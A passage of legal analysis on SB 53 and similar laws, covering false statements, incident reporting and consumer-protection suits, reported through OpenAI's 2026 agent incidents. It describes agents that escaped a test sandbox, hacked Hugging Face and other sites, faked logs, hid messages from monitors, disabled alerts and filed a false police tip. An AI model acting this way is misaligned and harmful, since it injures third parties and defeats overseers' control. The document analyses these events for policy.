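The Legislature did not specify whether the developer must prove that the exception applies or the Attorney General must prove that it does not. In a California civil case, each side normally has to prove the facts on which its own claim or defense depends. The exception is in a separate paragraph from the bans, which makes it look like a defense. The developer also has most of the evidence about what its staff knew and checked. Both points suggest that the developer has the burden of proof.

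The September analysis supports both readings. In its opening summary, the committee described the amendment as "exempting" honest and reasonable statements, which fits reading it as a defense. In its list of the bill's provisions, the committee wrote that a materially false or misleading statement "does not include" such a statement. Under that wording, the Attorney General would have to prove a lack of good faith or reasonableness as part of the violation.

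Under SB 53's whistleblower rules, once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to retaliation, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. The Legislature had to spell out that standard because it is higher than the one civil cases normally use, so the lack of a similar clause for false statements suggests only that the normal rules apply. A developer could argue instead that the Legislature knew how to place a burden on companies and chose not to do so for false statements. On balance, the developer probably has the burden, but the question will remain unsettled until a court decides it.

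Who bears the burden of proof may matter less than it seems. Another comment on the online summary guessed that it would be "pretty hard" to prove in court that a statement falls outside the exception. But even if the Attorney General had the burden, the office would need to disprove only one of the exception's two conditions, and it might be able to do so by showing that nobody checked the statement, even if it couldn't show that anyone lied.

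### Small developers and private lawsuits

A startup that lies about the catastrophic risk from its model violates SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements, but it owes no penalty under the law, which fines only large developers.

California's Unfair Competition Law might fill this gap. It prohibits unlawful business practices, and California courts let plaintiffs use it to sue over violations of other statutes. Under it, the Attorney General, district attorneys and some city attorneys can seek court orders and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 53 leaves room for such a case because it preserves remedies under other laws.

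An official's case against a startup under the Unfair Competition Law would have a good chance of succeeding, because the Legislature evidently meant the risk ban to bind startups. It limited the compliance ban to large developers but applied the risk ban to developers of every size. A startup would object that the Legislature wanted to spare smaller companies, and the findings do mention avoiding burdens on them. But the findings refer to smaller companies "behind the frontier", which hardly describes a startup that trains a frontier model.

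Private lawsuits are more doubtful. Individuals can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if an unlawful practice cost them money or property. SB 53 allows only the Attorney General to recover its civil penalty, but it does not expressly rule out other lawsuits. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers use the Unfair Competition Law to sue over violations of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed that law's private right of action. A developer would have to persuade a court that the Legislature meant SB 53 to bar such suits even though the law does not say so.

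Even if a court allowed private suits, few people could bring one. A customer who bought a subscription because of a false safety claim could ask for her money back and for an order barring the developer from repeating the claim, but the Unfair Competition Law does not provide damages. Someone who never paid the developer usually could not sue, although a catastrophe could harm him just as much.

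### The New York and Illinois versions

New York and Illinois have almost the same bans and the same exception. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both ban all frontier developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban on such statements about compliance, and the penalties, cover only large frontier developers.

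The laws differ most clearly on private lawsuits. The New York and Illinois laws both specify that they create no private right of action, so private parties cannot sue a developer simply for breaking them. Both laws preserve remedies under other laws, however, so a deceived customer could still bring an ordinary consumer-protection claim. California's law has no comparable disclaimer, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication.

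New York's original ban applied only if a developer "knowingly" put a falsehood, or a materially misleading statement or omission, into a document it produced under the act, according to the National Law Review's summary. In 2026 the state replaced that ban with California's wording, which doesn't expressly cover omissions but does cover careless falsehoods and statements made outside those documents, such as in interviews.

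New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each topic, while a framework in California must describe how the developer "approaches" it. A more detailed framework would make a false claim of compliance easier to prove. Illinois does not require developers to have a framework until January 2028, a year after the rest of its law takes effect. But its definition of a framework is not limited to documents written for Illinois, so a false claim in 2027 about complying with a framework published for California might already violate the Illinois ban.

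### One sentence under different facts

Suppose a large developer writes in a blog post, "No model is used internally until our safety committee has reviewed its risk assessment." This sentence describes a present practice, so it can be false. If the assessments cover catastrophic risk, the sentence is about managing that risk, and the ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies.

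The compliance ban applies to the sentence in the blog post only if the sentence is also about the developer's framework. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer reviews assessments before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, so a framework might allow small internal trials without review. A developer could follow such a framework and still violate the risk ban, because its blog post claims a review before any use.

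If the committee reviewed 39 models and missed one, the sentence is false, since "no model" allows no exceptions, but whether it is materially false depends on the model. Few officials would care about a small model that sorts customer emails. They would care if engineers had spent two weeks using the company's most capable model, with access to its own code, before anyone reviewed the risks.

The developer could then invoke the good-faith exception. If the writer of the post checked the committee's log, and the log wrongly listed 40 reviews, the statement was probably honest and reasonable. If the committee's chair approved the post after complaining about the missed review, the statement was neither. If the committee missed the review a month after the post appeared, the statement was accurate when the developer published it, so the Attorney General would need to find a later repetition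 of the claim or show that the missed review violated the framework.

The sentence could mislead even if the committee never missed a review. Suppose the committee approves every model in five minutes after reading a one-page summary, and has never asked a question. It has literally "reviewed" each assessment, but readers would assume that somebody examined the evidence and was prepared to say no. This is arguably worse than one missed review, because it affects every model. The developer might answer that the members are experts who had followed the tests for weeks, so a short meeting proves little. Minutes and emails could show whether that was true. If it was not, the developer would struggle to claim good faith, since it designed the procedure and knew how it worked.

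Finally, suppose the committee properly reviewed every model until last week, when the company began letting engineers use models before sending the assessments. The blog post is two months old and still online. SB 53 prohibits making a false statement but contains no general duty to correct an old one, so a dated post is probably safe. An undated web page is riskier, because visitors will read its present tense as describing current practice.

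If the chief executive repeats the sentence in an interview tomorrow, she makes a new statement that is false. She may not know about the change, but the company would still have to explain why nobody told her before the interview. If the rule was also in the framework, the developer could argue that it may leave the old framework online during the 30 days it has to publish a material change, but that grace period would not cover the interview.

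## The duty to report safety incidents

To prove that a developer made a false statement about its safety practices, the Attorney General needs evidence of what happened inside the company, and an incident report can supply some. For example, if a developer's website describes its test environments as sealed off from the internet, and the developer later reports that a model got out of one, the report conflicts with the website. The report's date also helps establish what the company knew when it made later statements and whether it can claim good faith.

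Without compulsory reports, outsiders depend on what companies choose to release. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a database of incidents involving AI agents, models that act on their own, for example by running software or using websites. It relies mostly on public reports, so METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed. Published accounts also tend to leave out the model's written reasoning and browsing history. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), these records can help investigators work out why something went wrong.

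### What California requires developers to report

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them, if death or bodily injury results
2. harm that follows from the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk
3. a developer losing control over a frontier model, if someone dies or is injured as a result
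4. a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior

Only the definition about deception can cover an event that has harmed nobody.

SB 53 gives the developer 15 days from discovering a safety incident to report it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law does not define discovery, and in a large company an engineer may see the signs of an incident weeks before anyone recognizes what they mean.

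The reporting form must ask for only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can also file reports, so a company attacked by a model could report the attack. The Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

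### What stays confidential

Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and communicate in writing. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required them to publish the assessments.

The final law exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from California's Public Records Act. The Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern is sensible for a report about an unfixed security flaw, but the exemption has no time limit, so it also covers reports about flaws fixed long ago.

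Because of the exemption, journalists and watchdogs cannot compare a developer's public claims with what it told the state. Officials can to some extent, because the Office may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. SB 53 has no similar clause for the internal-use summaries, which only staff with a specific need may see, so an Attorney General investigating a false claim might have to get the summaries from the developer.

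From January 1, 2027, the Office must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. There are so few frontier developers that the Office may struggle to include anything specific without identifying one. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

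### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The agents escaped that environment and searched for the answers to the test. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source and broke into dozens of the company's servers, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. No human had directed them to do this. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and that about 700 joined the attack.

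Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and announced it on July 16 without saying whose models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) publicly disclosed its role on July 21, which was fast if measured from the day its staff made the connection.

OpenAI's reporting of the incident looks slower when measured from the first warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5 after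 an outage, fixed the problems it had found and resumed testing. The company says the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board.

OpenAI left these earlier signs out of its July 21 disclosure, which it labeled preliminary, but described them in its August 26 report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a separate investigation the same day. They had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI responded, so OpenAI's own account is still the main source on what its staff understood in May and June. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's Attorney General has since opened an investigation and served a subpoena.

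### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at the August 10 hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". Neither statement, as quoted, explains how the Office applied the four definitions.

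Two of the definitions plainly do not cover the incident, because both require death or injury and nobody was reported killed or injured. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but the incident does not meet the definition of a loss of control. The definition about model weights would not apply even if the agents had reached the weights.

The definition about catastrophic risk is a little harder to apply. In the ordinary sense, a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage has not materialized when nothing close to that has happened. SB 53 does list autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from a developer's control among the events that can create such a risk, and this incident was both, so someone could argue that any resulting harm is enough. But that reading would make the injury requirement for loss of control almost pointless, because most escapes that did any damage would be reportable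 anyway.

That leaves deception, where the state's conclusion is open to doubt. The law excludes an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and it said afterward that what the agents did was misaligned with their assigned tasks. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

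Besides exploiting a software flaw, which isn't necessarily deceptive, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of the METR and Redwood investigation. Faking a log is a fairly clear way of deceiving whoever monitors it.

It is harder to say whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and wrote that AI agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. The Office could reply that agents cheating on a test are far from causing mass casualties, but this definition requires only an increase in risk, and the agents had just carried out one of the kinds of attack that SB 53 lists.

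OpenAI probably should have reported the incident, although a court could reasonably disagree. Snow spoke 16 days before the two August reports came out, so he may not have known about the faked logs. His view also wouldn't settle the matter in court. The good-faith exception for false statements does not cover a failure to report. But a judge would probably set a low penalty, because OpenAI had already told the public about the incident and the state shared its reading.

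### How the Legislature narrowed the definitions

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out broader definitions in its July 2025 analysis of the bill.

| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or changes to or removal of, model weights | Any unauthorized case | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm when a risk of over 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, materializes | The same, but with a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries |
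| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Any case outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The Hugging Face incident would very likely have been reportable under the draft. Hugging Face had to contain and investigate the break-in, and a court could well have treated the cost as damage to the company's rights in money. The agents' deception of OpenAI would also have counted, with no need to debate catastrophic risk.

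By September 2025, amendments had limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. There was a case for this, since under the July draft a developer might have had to report an engineer who opened a file of weights without permission, and the state would have had to review the report. But the amendments also excluded most near misses from reporting, and near misses are useful for checking safety claims because they show that a safeguard has failed before anyone gets hurt.

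State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, defended it to KQED in July as "meaningful and impactful". In September, he told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

### Other incidents, and how long they took to surface

From mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. OpenAI learned of the edits weeks before Reuters exposed them in September but had not told the public. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had chosen not to disclose the event because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". On September 9, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June,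 according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

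In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took two months to detect and report this, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

A reporting deadline would shorten only some of these delays. OpenAI knew about the German forum but did not disclose it, so a legal duty to report would have required disclosure. Part of Anthropic's delay came before it noticed the false tip, and a deadline that runs from discovery would not shorten that part. The law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents.

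SB 53 probably did not require developers to report any of these events, since none is known to have injured anyone. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events", and that voluntary disclosure has limits.

Voluntary disclosures can create legal risk, because the ban on misleading statements covers what a company says about an incident even if it had no duty to report it. On July 28, OpenAI wrote that it had found "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services, and that "based on our review to date" it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. Both OpenAI and Anthropic later admitted that their incidents went further than first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than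 first thought*. OpenAI's later admission alone would not make its July statement unlawful, because the statement covered only what the review had found by then. The Attorney General would need evidence that OpenAI's staff already knew of something worse.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On July 15, six days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, its chief global affairs officer praised the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps toward "a common baseline" (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). The Next Web reported that on August 21, OpenAI asked California to go further and have developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

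Lehane (2026) later explained the disclosure part of the request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. A developer would have to give prompt written notice to the affected organizations if its model got past another organization's security without authorization and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information.

That would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably the Medicare breach. It might not cover the false police tip, because anyone can send a tip through a public form without bypassing any security. The edits to the German forum could fall outside it for the same reason. The notice would go to the affected organizations, so neither the state nor the public would necessarily hear about the incident.

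Critics focused on OpenAI's record and motives. The company had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, and Nathan Calvin of Encode found its claim of support "a little funny", though he welcomed the request. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure 18 days earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, said the added costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the rules might be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often could not absorb the cost of regulation.

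Cost is a reasonable objection to requiring developers to monitor every training run, which takes staff and computing power, but a weak objection to requiring them to notify victims, since telling a company that a model has hacked it costs very little.

California's legislative session was almost over when OpenAI made its request. On September 9, Lehane endorsed four other California bills, none of which, as he described them, dealt with reporting incidents like these. He also said OpenAI was developing its own framework for reporting serious cases of misalignment. OpenAI could make that reporting framework enforceable without new legislation. If it promised in its SB 53 safety framework to disclose lesser incidents, the Attorney General could sue over a breach.

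### Deadlines in New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, once their laws take effect in January 2027. The shorter deadline will apply only to incidents that must be reported, and both laws follow California's closely, so another break-in like the one at Hugging Face could lead to the same argument about whether anyone had to report it.

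The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, sets a reporting deadline for each kind of harm.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
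| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California, by contrast, requires only one short statement from a developer.

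OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20, so under the code its first report would have been due by July 25. It told the AI Office about the incident. Herbosch and Bastians explain in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that it was reportable under the AI Act, but they warn that future incidents may not be. For example, the Act does not apply to research and testing on models before they reach the market, so an incident involving only a research prototype might not be reportable. The model behind most of the attack was such a prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release.

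A report to the AI Office could still matter in an American case. It records what the company believed within days of the incident, and California's Attorney General could demand a copy from the company and compare it with what the company told the public that week.

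## Consumer-protection law and the state lawsuits against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, four months after the Hugging Face break-in, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models. He brought the case under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which applies to any business that deceives people. Consumer-protection laws like this one cover many more statements than SB 53 does, and a company usually can't defend itself by showing that it believed what it said.

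### The test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, set out its test in a 1983 policy statement that courts have largely followed. The FTC has to show that:

1. a company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers
2. those consumers were acting reasonably under the circumstances
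3. the point was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did

The FTC can find a claim deceptive without showing that it misled anyone. It considers the overall impression the claim gives, so a half-truth can be deceptive. If a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. It also presumes that explicit claims are material, since a company has little reason to advertise something it thinks no buyer cares about.

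A claim can be deceptive under section 5 without any intent to deceive. If a developer advertises that it deletes customers' conversations after 30 days, but a software error causes it to keep them for a year, the claim is deceptive even if everyone at the company believed it. SB 53's good-faith exception might excuse a similar mistake about catastrophic risk, but section 5 has no such exception.

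The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If a developer advertises, without testing its model, that the model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent, it violates section 5 even if the claim turns out to be true. This rule could be very useful for challenging safety claims, because proving that nobody ran a test is much easier than proving what a model can do.

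Every state has its own consumer-protection statute, and most resemble section 5 of the FTC Act. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the Attorney General must show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but not that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. A few states require the plaintiff to prove more. Colorado, for example, generally requires proof that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

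State officials can often punish a first offense more severely than the FTC can. The FTC generally cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first deceptive statement, and the Supreme Court's decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) made it harder for the agency to recover consumers' money. The FTC usually obtains an order instead, which often lasts 20 years. A company that breaks the order can owe more than $50,000 per violation.

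### How broken privacy policies became deception

The closest precedent for SB 53 is California's Online Privacy Protection Act, in force since July 2004. It requires commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy. The Legislature listed topics the policy must cover but let companies decide most of what to promise. A company violates the act if it breaks its own policy knowingly and willfully, or negligently and materially.

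The act contains no penalties, so officials enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, expects officials to enforce AB 2013 the same way. That California law requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, and it also lacks an enforcement provision.

The FTC began bringing privacy cases in 1998, when most websites that posted a privacy policy did so voluntarily. It reasoned that a company that posts a rule about personal data is telling readers that it follows the rule, so the statement is false if the company does something else. Under this reasoning, the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company never meant to keep its word, which is the usual difficulty with promises. Courts have seldom tested the reasoning because nearly every company accused in this way has settled.

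In 2011, the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing it to be shared. Facebook settled without paying a penalty and accepted an order against further misrepresentations. The FTC later concluded that Facebook had broken the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. It also had to create a privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to personally certify compliance.

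A safety framework resembles a privacy policy in that a company writes it, publishes it and is best placed to know whether its staff follow it. The FTC could therefore use the same reasoning against a developer that breaks its framework. Materiality would be harder to establish, because the FTC would have to show that the framework's promises could affect customers' choices. Few customers read a framework before subscribing, and it mostly concerns dangers to people who may never buy anything from the developer, whereas a privacy policy describes what will happen to the reader's own data.

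### When a company's account of its own conduct is commercial speech

Consumer-protection law applies to commercial speech, so a developer might argue that its essays and blog posts about safety are contributions to a public debate. Nike made a similar argument in the 1990s, when critics accused it of using factories that underpaid and mistreated workers. Nike denied this in press releases, letters to newspapers, and letters to university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued, alleging the denials were false.

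The California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three in 2002, in a case best known as *Nike v. Kasky*. It held that speech is commercial when a business makes factual statements about its own products or operations to promote sales, whether to customers or to people likely to influence them, such as reporters. Nike's statements qualified even though they were about factory conditions rather than shoes. The court did not decide whether they were false. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it, and Nike settled for $1.5 million, which went to a group that monitors factories.

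Under that test, a developer's blog post about how it contains its models during testing probably counts as commercial speech. The developer is a business, the post makes factual claims about the developer's operations, and its readers include business customers and technology reporters. An executive's prediction that AI could destroy civilization probably would not count, because it is an opinion about the world.

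A framework that a developer publishes only because SB 53 requires it falls somewhere in between, since the developer could argue that it was obeying the law, not promoting anything. OpenAI would find it harder to argue this about its Preparedness Framework, which since May 2026 has not been the document it designates under SB 53. By making the Preparedness Framework voluntary, OpenAI may have weakened a claim against it under SB 53 and strengthened one under consumer-protection law.

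### Early cases about AI claims

In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General reached one of the first settlements over a company's claims about the accuracy of generative AI. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' conditions for medical staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate," or rate of serious fabrications, of less than 1 in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals.

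Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures in the next five years, it would either explain what they meant and how it calculated them, or have an independent auditor check them. It also had to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. A developer that publishes the rate at which its model refuses dangerous requests makes a similar claim, because the rate depends heavily on which requests the developer tried.

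The FTC has mostly pursued sellers whose AI products did less than promised. In 2025, for example, it acted against Workado, which advertised that its tool could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text.

The FTC has also retreated in one respect. In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews. The FTC had accused Rytr of giving its users the means to deceive others, whereas Workado had made a false claim of its own. So the agency still appears willing to act against false claims about an AI product, but it is not known to have brought a case over a frontier developer's statements about severe risks. States have gone further than the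 FTC by suing OpenAI.

### What California accuses OpenAI of

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "repeatedly assured users and the public" that it had appropriate safeguards, and that these assurances were misleading to customers and the public. The main assurances, and the facts the state cites against them, are as follows.

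| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems |
| It tested models in sandboxes strong enough to hold them | The environment was "flawed and exploitable", and OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times |
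| It had appropriate safeguards throughout development | OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while training models and experimenting with them |
| It would monitor models continuously and robustly | OpenAI did not put the promised monitoring in place |

The last promise comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). *OpenAI lost control of AI agents over 80 times, California alleges* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI did not monitor models' reasoning live in the relevant training and evaluation environments.

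The monitoring allegation is probably the strongest, because records can show what OpenAI monitored and when. OpenAI could still dispute what it had promised. A company might continuously record a model's actions and network traffic without reading the model's reasoning in real time, and one of OpenAI's tools did flag suspicious activity in June. The state will have to show that a reasonable reader would have expected more monitoring than that.

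The allegation about removed safeguards seems weaker as a claim of deception. OpenAI has openly described in its system cards how it tests versions of models that don't refuse dangerous requests, because testers learn little about what a model could do when it refuses. The state's better argument is that OpenAI told the public its test environments were secure but did not make up for the missing safeguards with stronger containment.

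OpenAI itself gave the figure of 80 to the Attorney General's office. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If OpenAI presented those 27 as a full account, the state could call that a half-truth. But a company may reasonably publish only its more serious cases if it says so, and the two figures may cover different kinds of events.

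Accounts already conflict over how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company, but OpenAI wrote in its August report that its own monitoring had raised an alarm on July 19. If the August account is right, OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alarm, though late.

The state also uses OpenAI's later disclosures against it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited the company's October announcement that agents used inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited OpenAI research which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures are good evidence of what OpenAI knew by the autumn, but weaker evidence that an assurance it gave in the spring was false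 at the time.

Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, and he alleges that the company "failed to substantially comply". He described its response as "a smattering of publicly available information", together with blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). The lawsuit gives the state another way to get the records, because a party to a case can ask a judge to order the other side to hand over evidence.

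### Why California did not sue for SB 53's penalties

The complaint's caption lists the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance, but it does not list SB 53. The state seeks the Unfair Competition Law's penalties of $2,500 per violation, not SB 53's $1 million. It could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, by treating a violation of it as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

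SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case. The state would have had to show that OpenAI's assurances about its test environments concerned either catastrophic risk or compliance with its framework, and OpenAI could have invoked the good-faith exception. A claim for failure to report would also have contradicted a state agency, which had already announced that the Hugging Face incident did not have to be reported.

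The state reportedly relies on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but by the time the agents attacked in July, OpenAI had designated the vaguer Frontier Governance Framework under SB 53. This change is another obstacle to a claim under SB 53, but it doesn't matter under consumer-protection law. The Preparedness Framework was a public statement, and the state can sue over it if it misled people.

The lower penalty can still add up to a large total. The state would need 400 violations at $2,500 each to reach $1 million, but courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of times a misleading message reached people. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 per violation, over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Judges also consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, what the defendant can afford, and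 whether the misconduct was willful. The willfulness factor may explain why Bonta accuses OpenAI of acting "knowingly" even though he doesn't have to prove it.

Bonta also left the state's False Advertising Law out of the caption, although his office has used it alongside the Unfair Competition Law in other cases, such as *People v. Hyundai*. The False Advertising Law carries a separate penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, but it requires proof that the company knew, or should have known, that its statement was untrue or misleading. The omission suggests that the state sees the case as mainly about dangerous conduct and only partly about advertising.

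### What the state wants the court to order

The nuisance claim does not depend on anything OpenAI told the public. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. As Arntz explains, the state argues that unsafe testing interferes with people's ability to safely use their property, including computers. Courts usually apply this law to polluted water and blocked roads, and more recently to lead paint, so OpenAI will probably dispute whether it extends to software tests. But if the state wins this claim, the court could require changes even if it finds none of OpenAI's statements deceptive.

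California asks for an injunction ordering OpenAI to change its practices and for an order to end the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay the civil penalties. The injunction could matter most because it could force OpenAI to change its test environments as well as its wording.

A coalition of attorneys general had already called on OpenAI after the breach to stop the tests that led to it until the company could show that they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25, Headwaters Wire reports, but the pause ended on October 1.

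### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He added that the company had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

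This is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI is unusually reckless, but not to the charge that it misled people. If all labs struggle to contain their agents, they all have reason to be careful about what they promise. Improvements made after July could persuade a judge that an injunction is unnecessary or that the penalty should be lower, but they don't make an earlier statement accurate.

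OpenAI will have better arguments in court, where its first response was due no earlier than mid-December. It could call words like "robust" and "appropriate" puffery. It could also question whether its paying customers cared how it tested experimental models, since they mostly want ChatGPT to answer questions and write code.

The state has a fairly good answer to the second argument under California law. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), customers had bought locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the California Supreme Court recognized that some buyers care where and how a company makes a product. By the same logic, a subscriber might care whether a developer's experiments endanger other people's computers. Evidence that customers did care would still help the state, such as questions about containment from businesses considering OpenAI's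 products.

### Florida's lawsuit and the eight that followed

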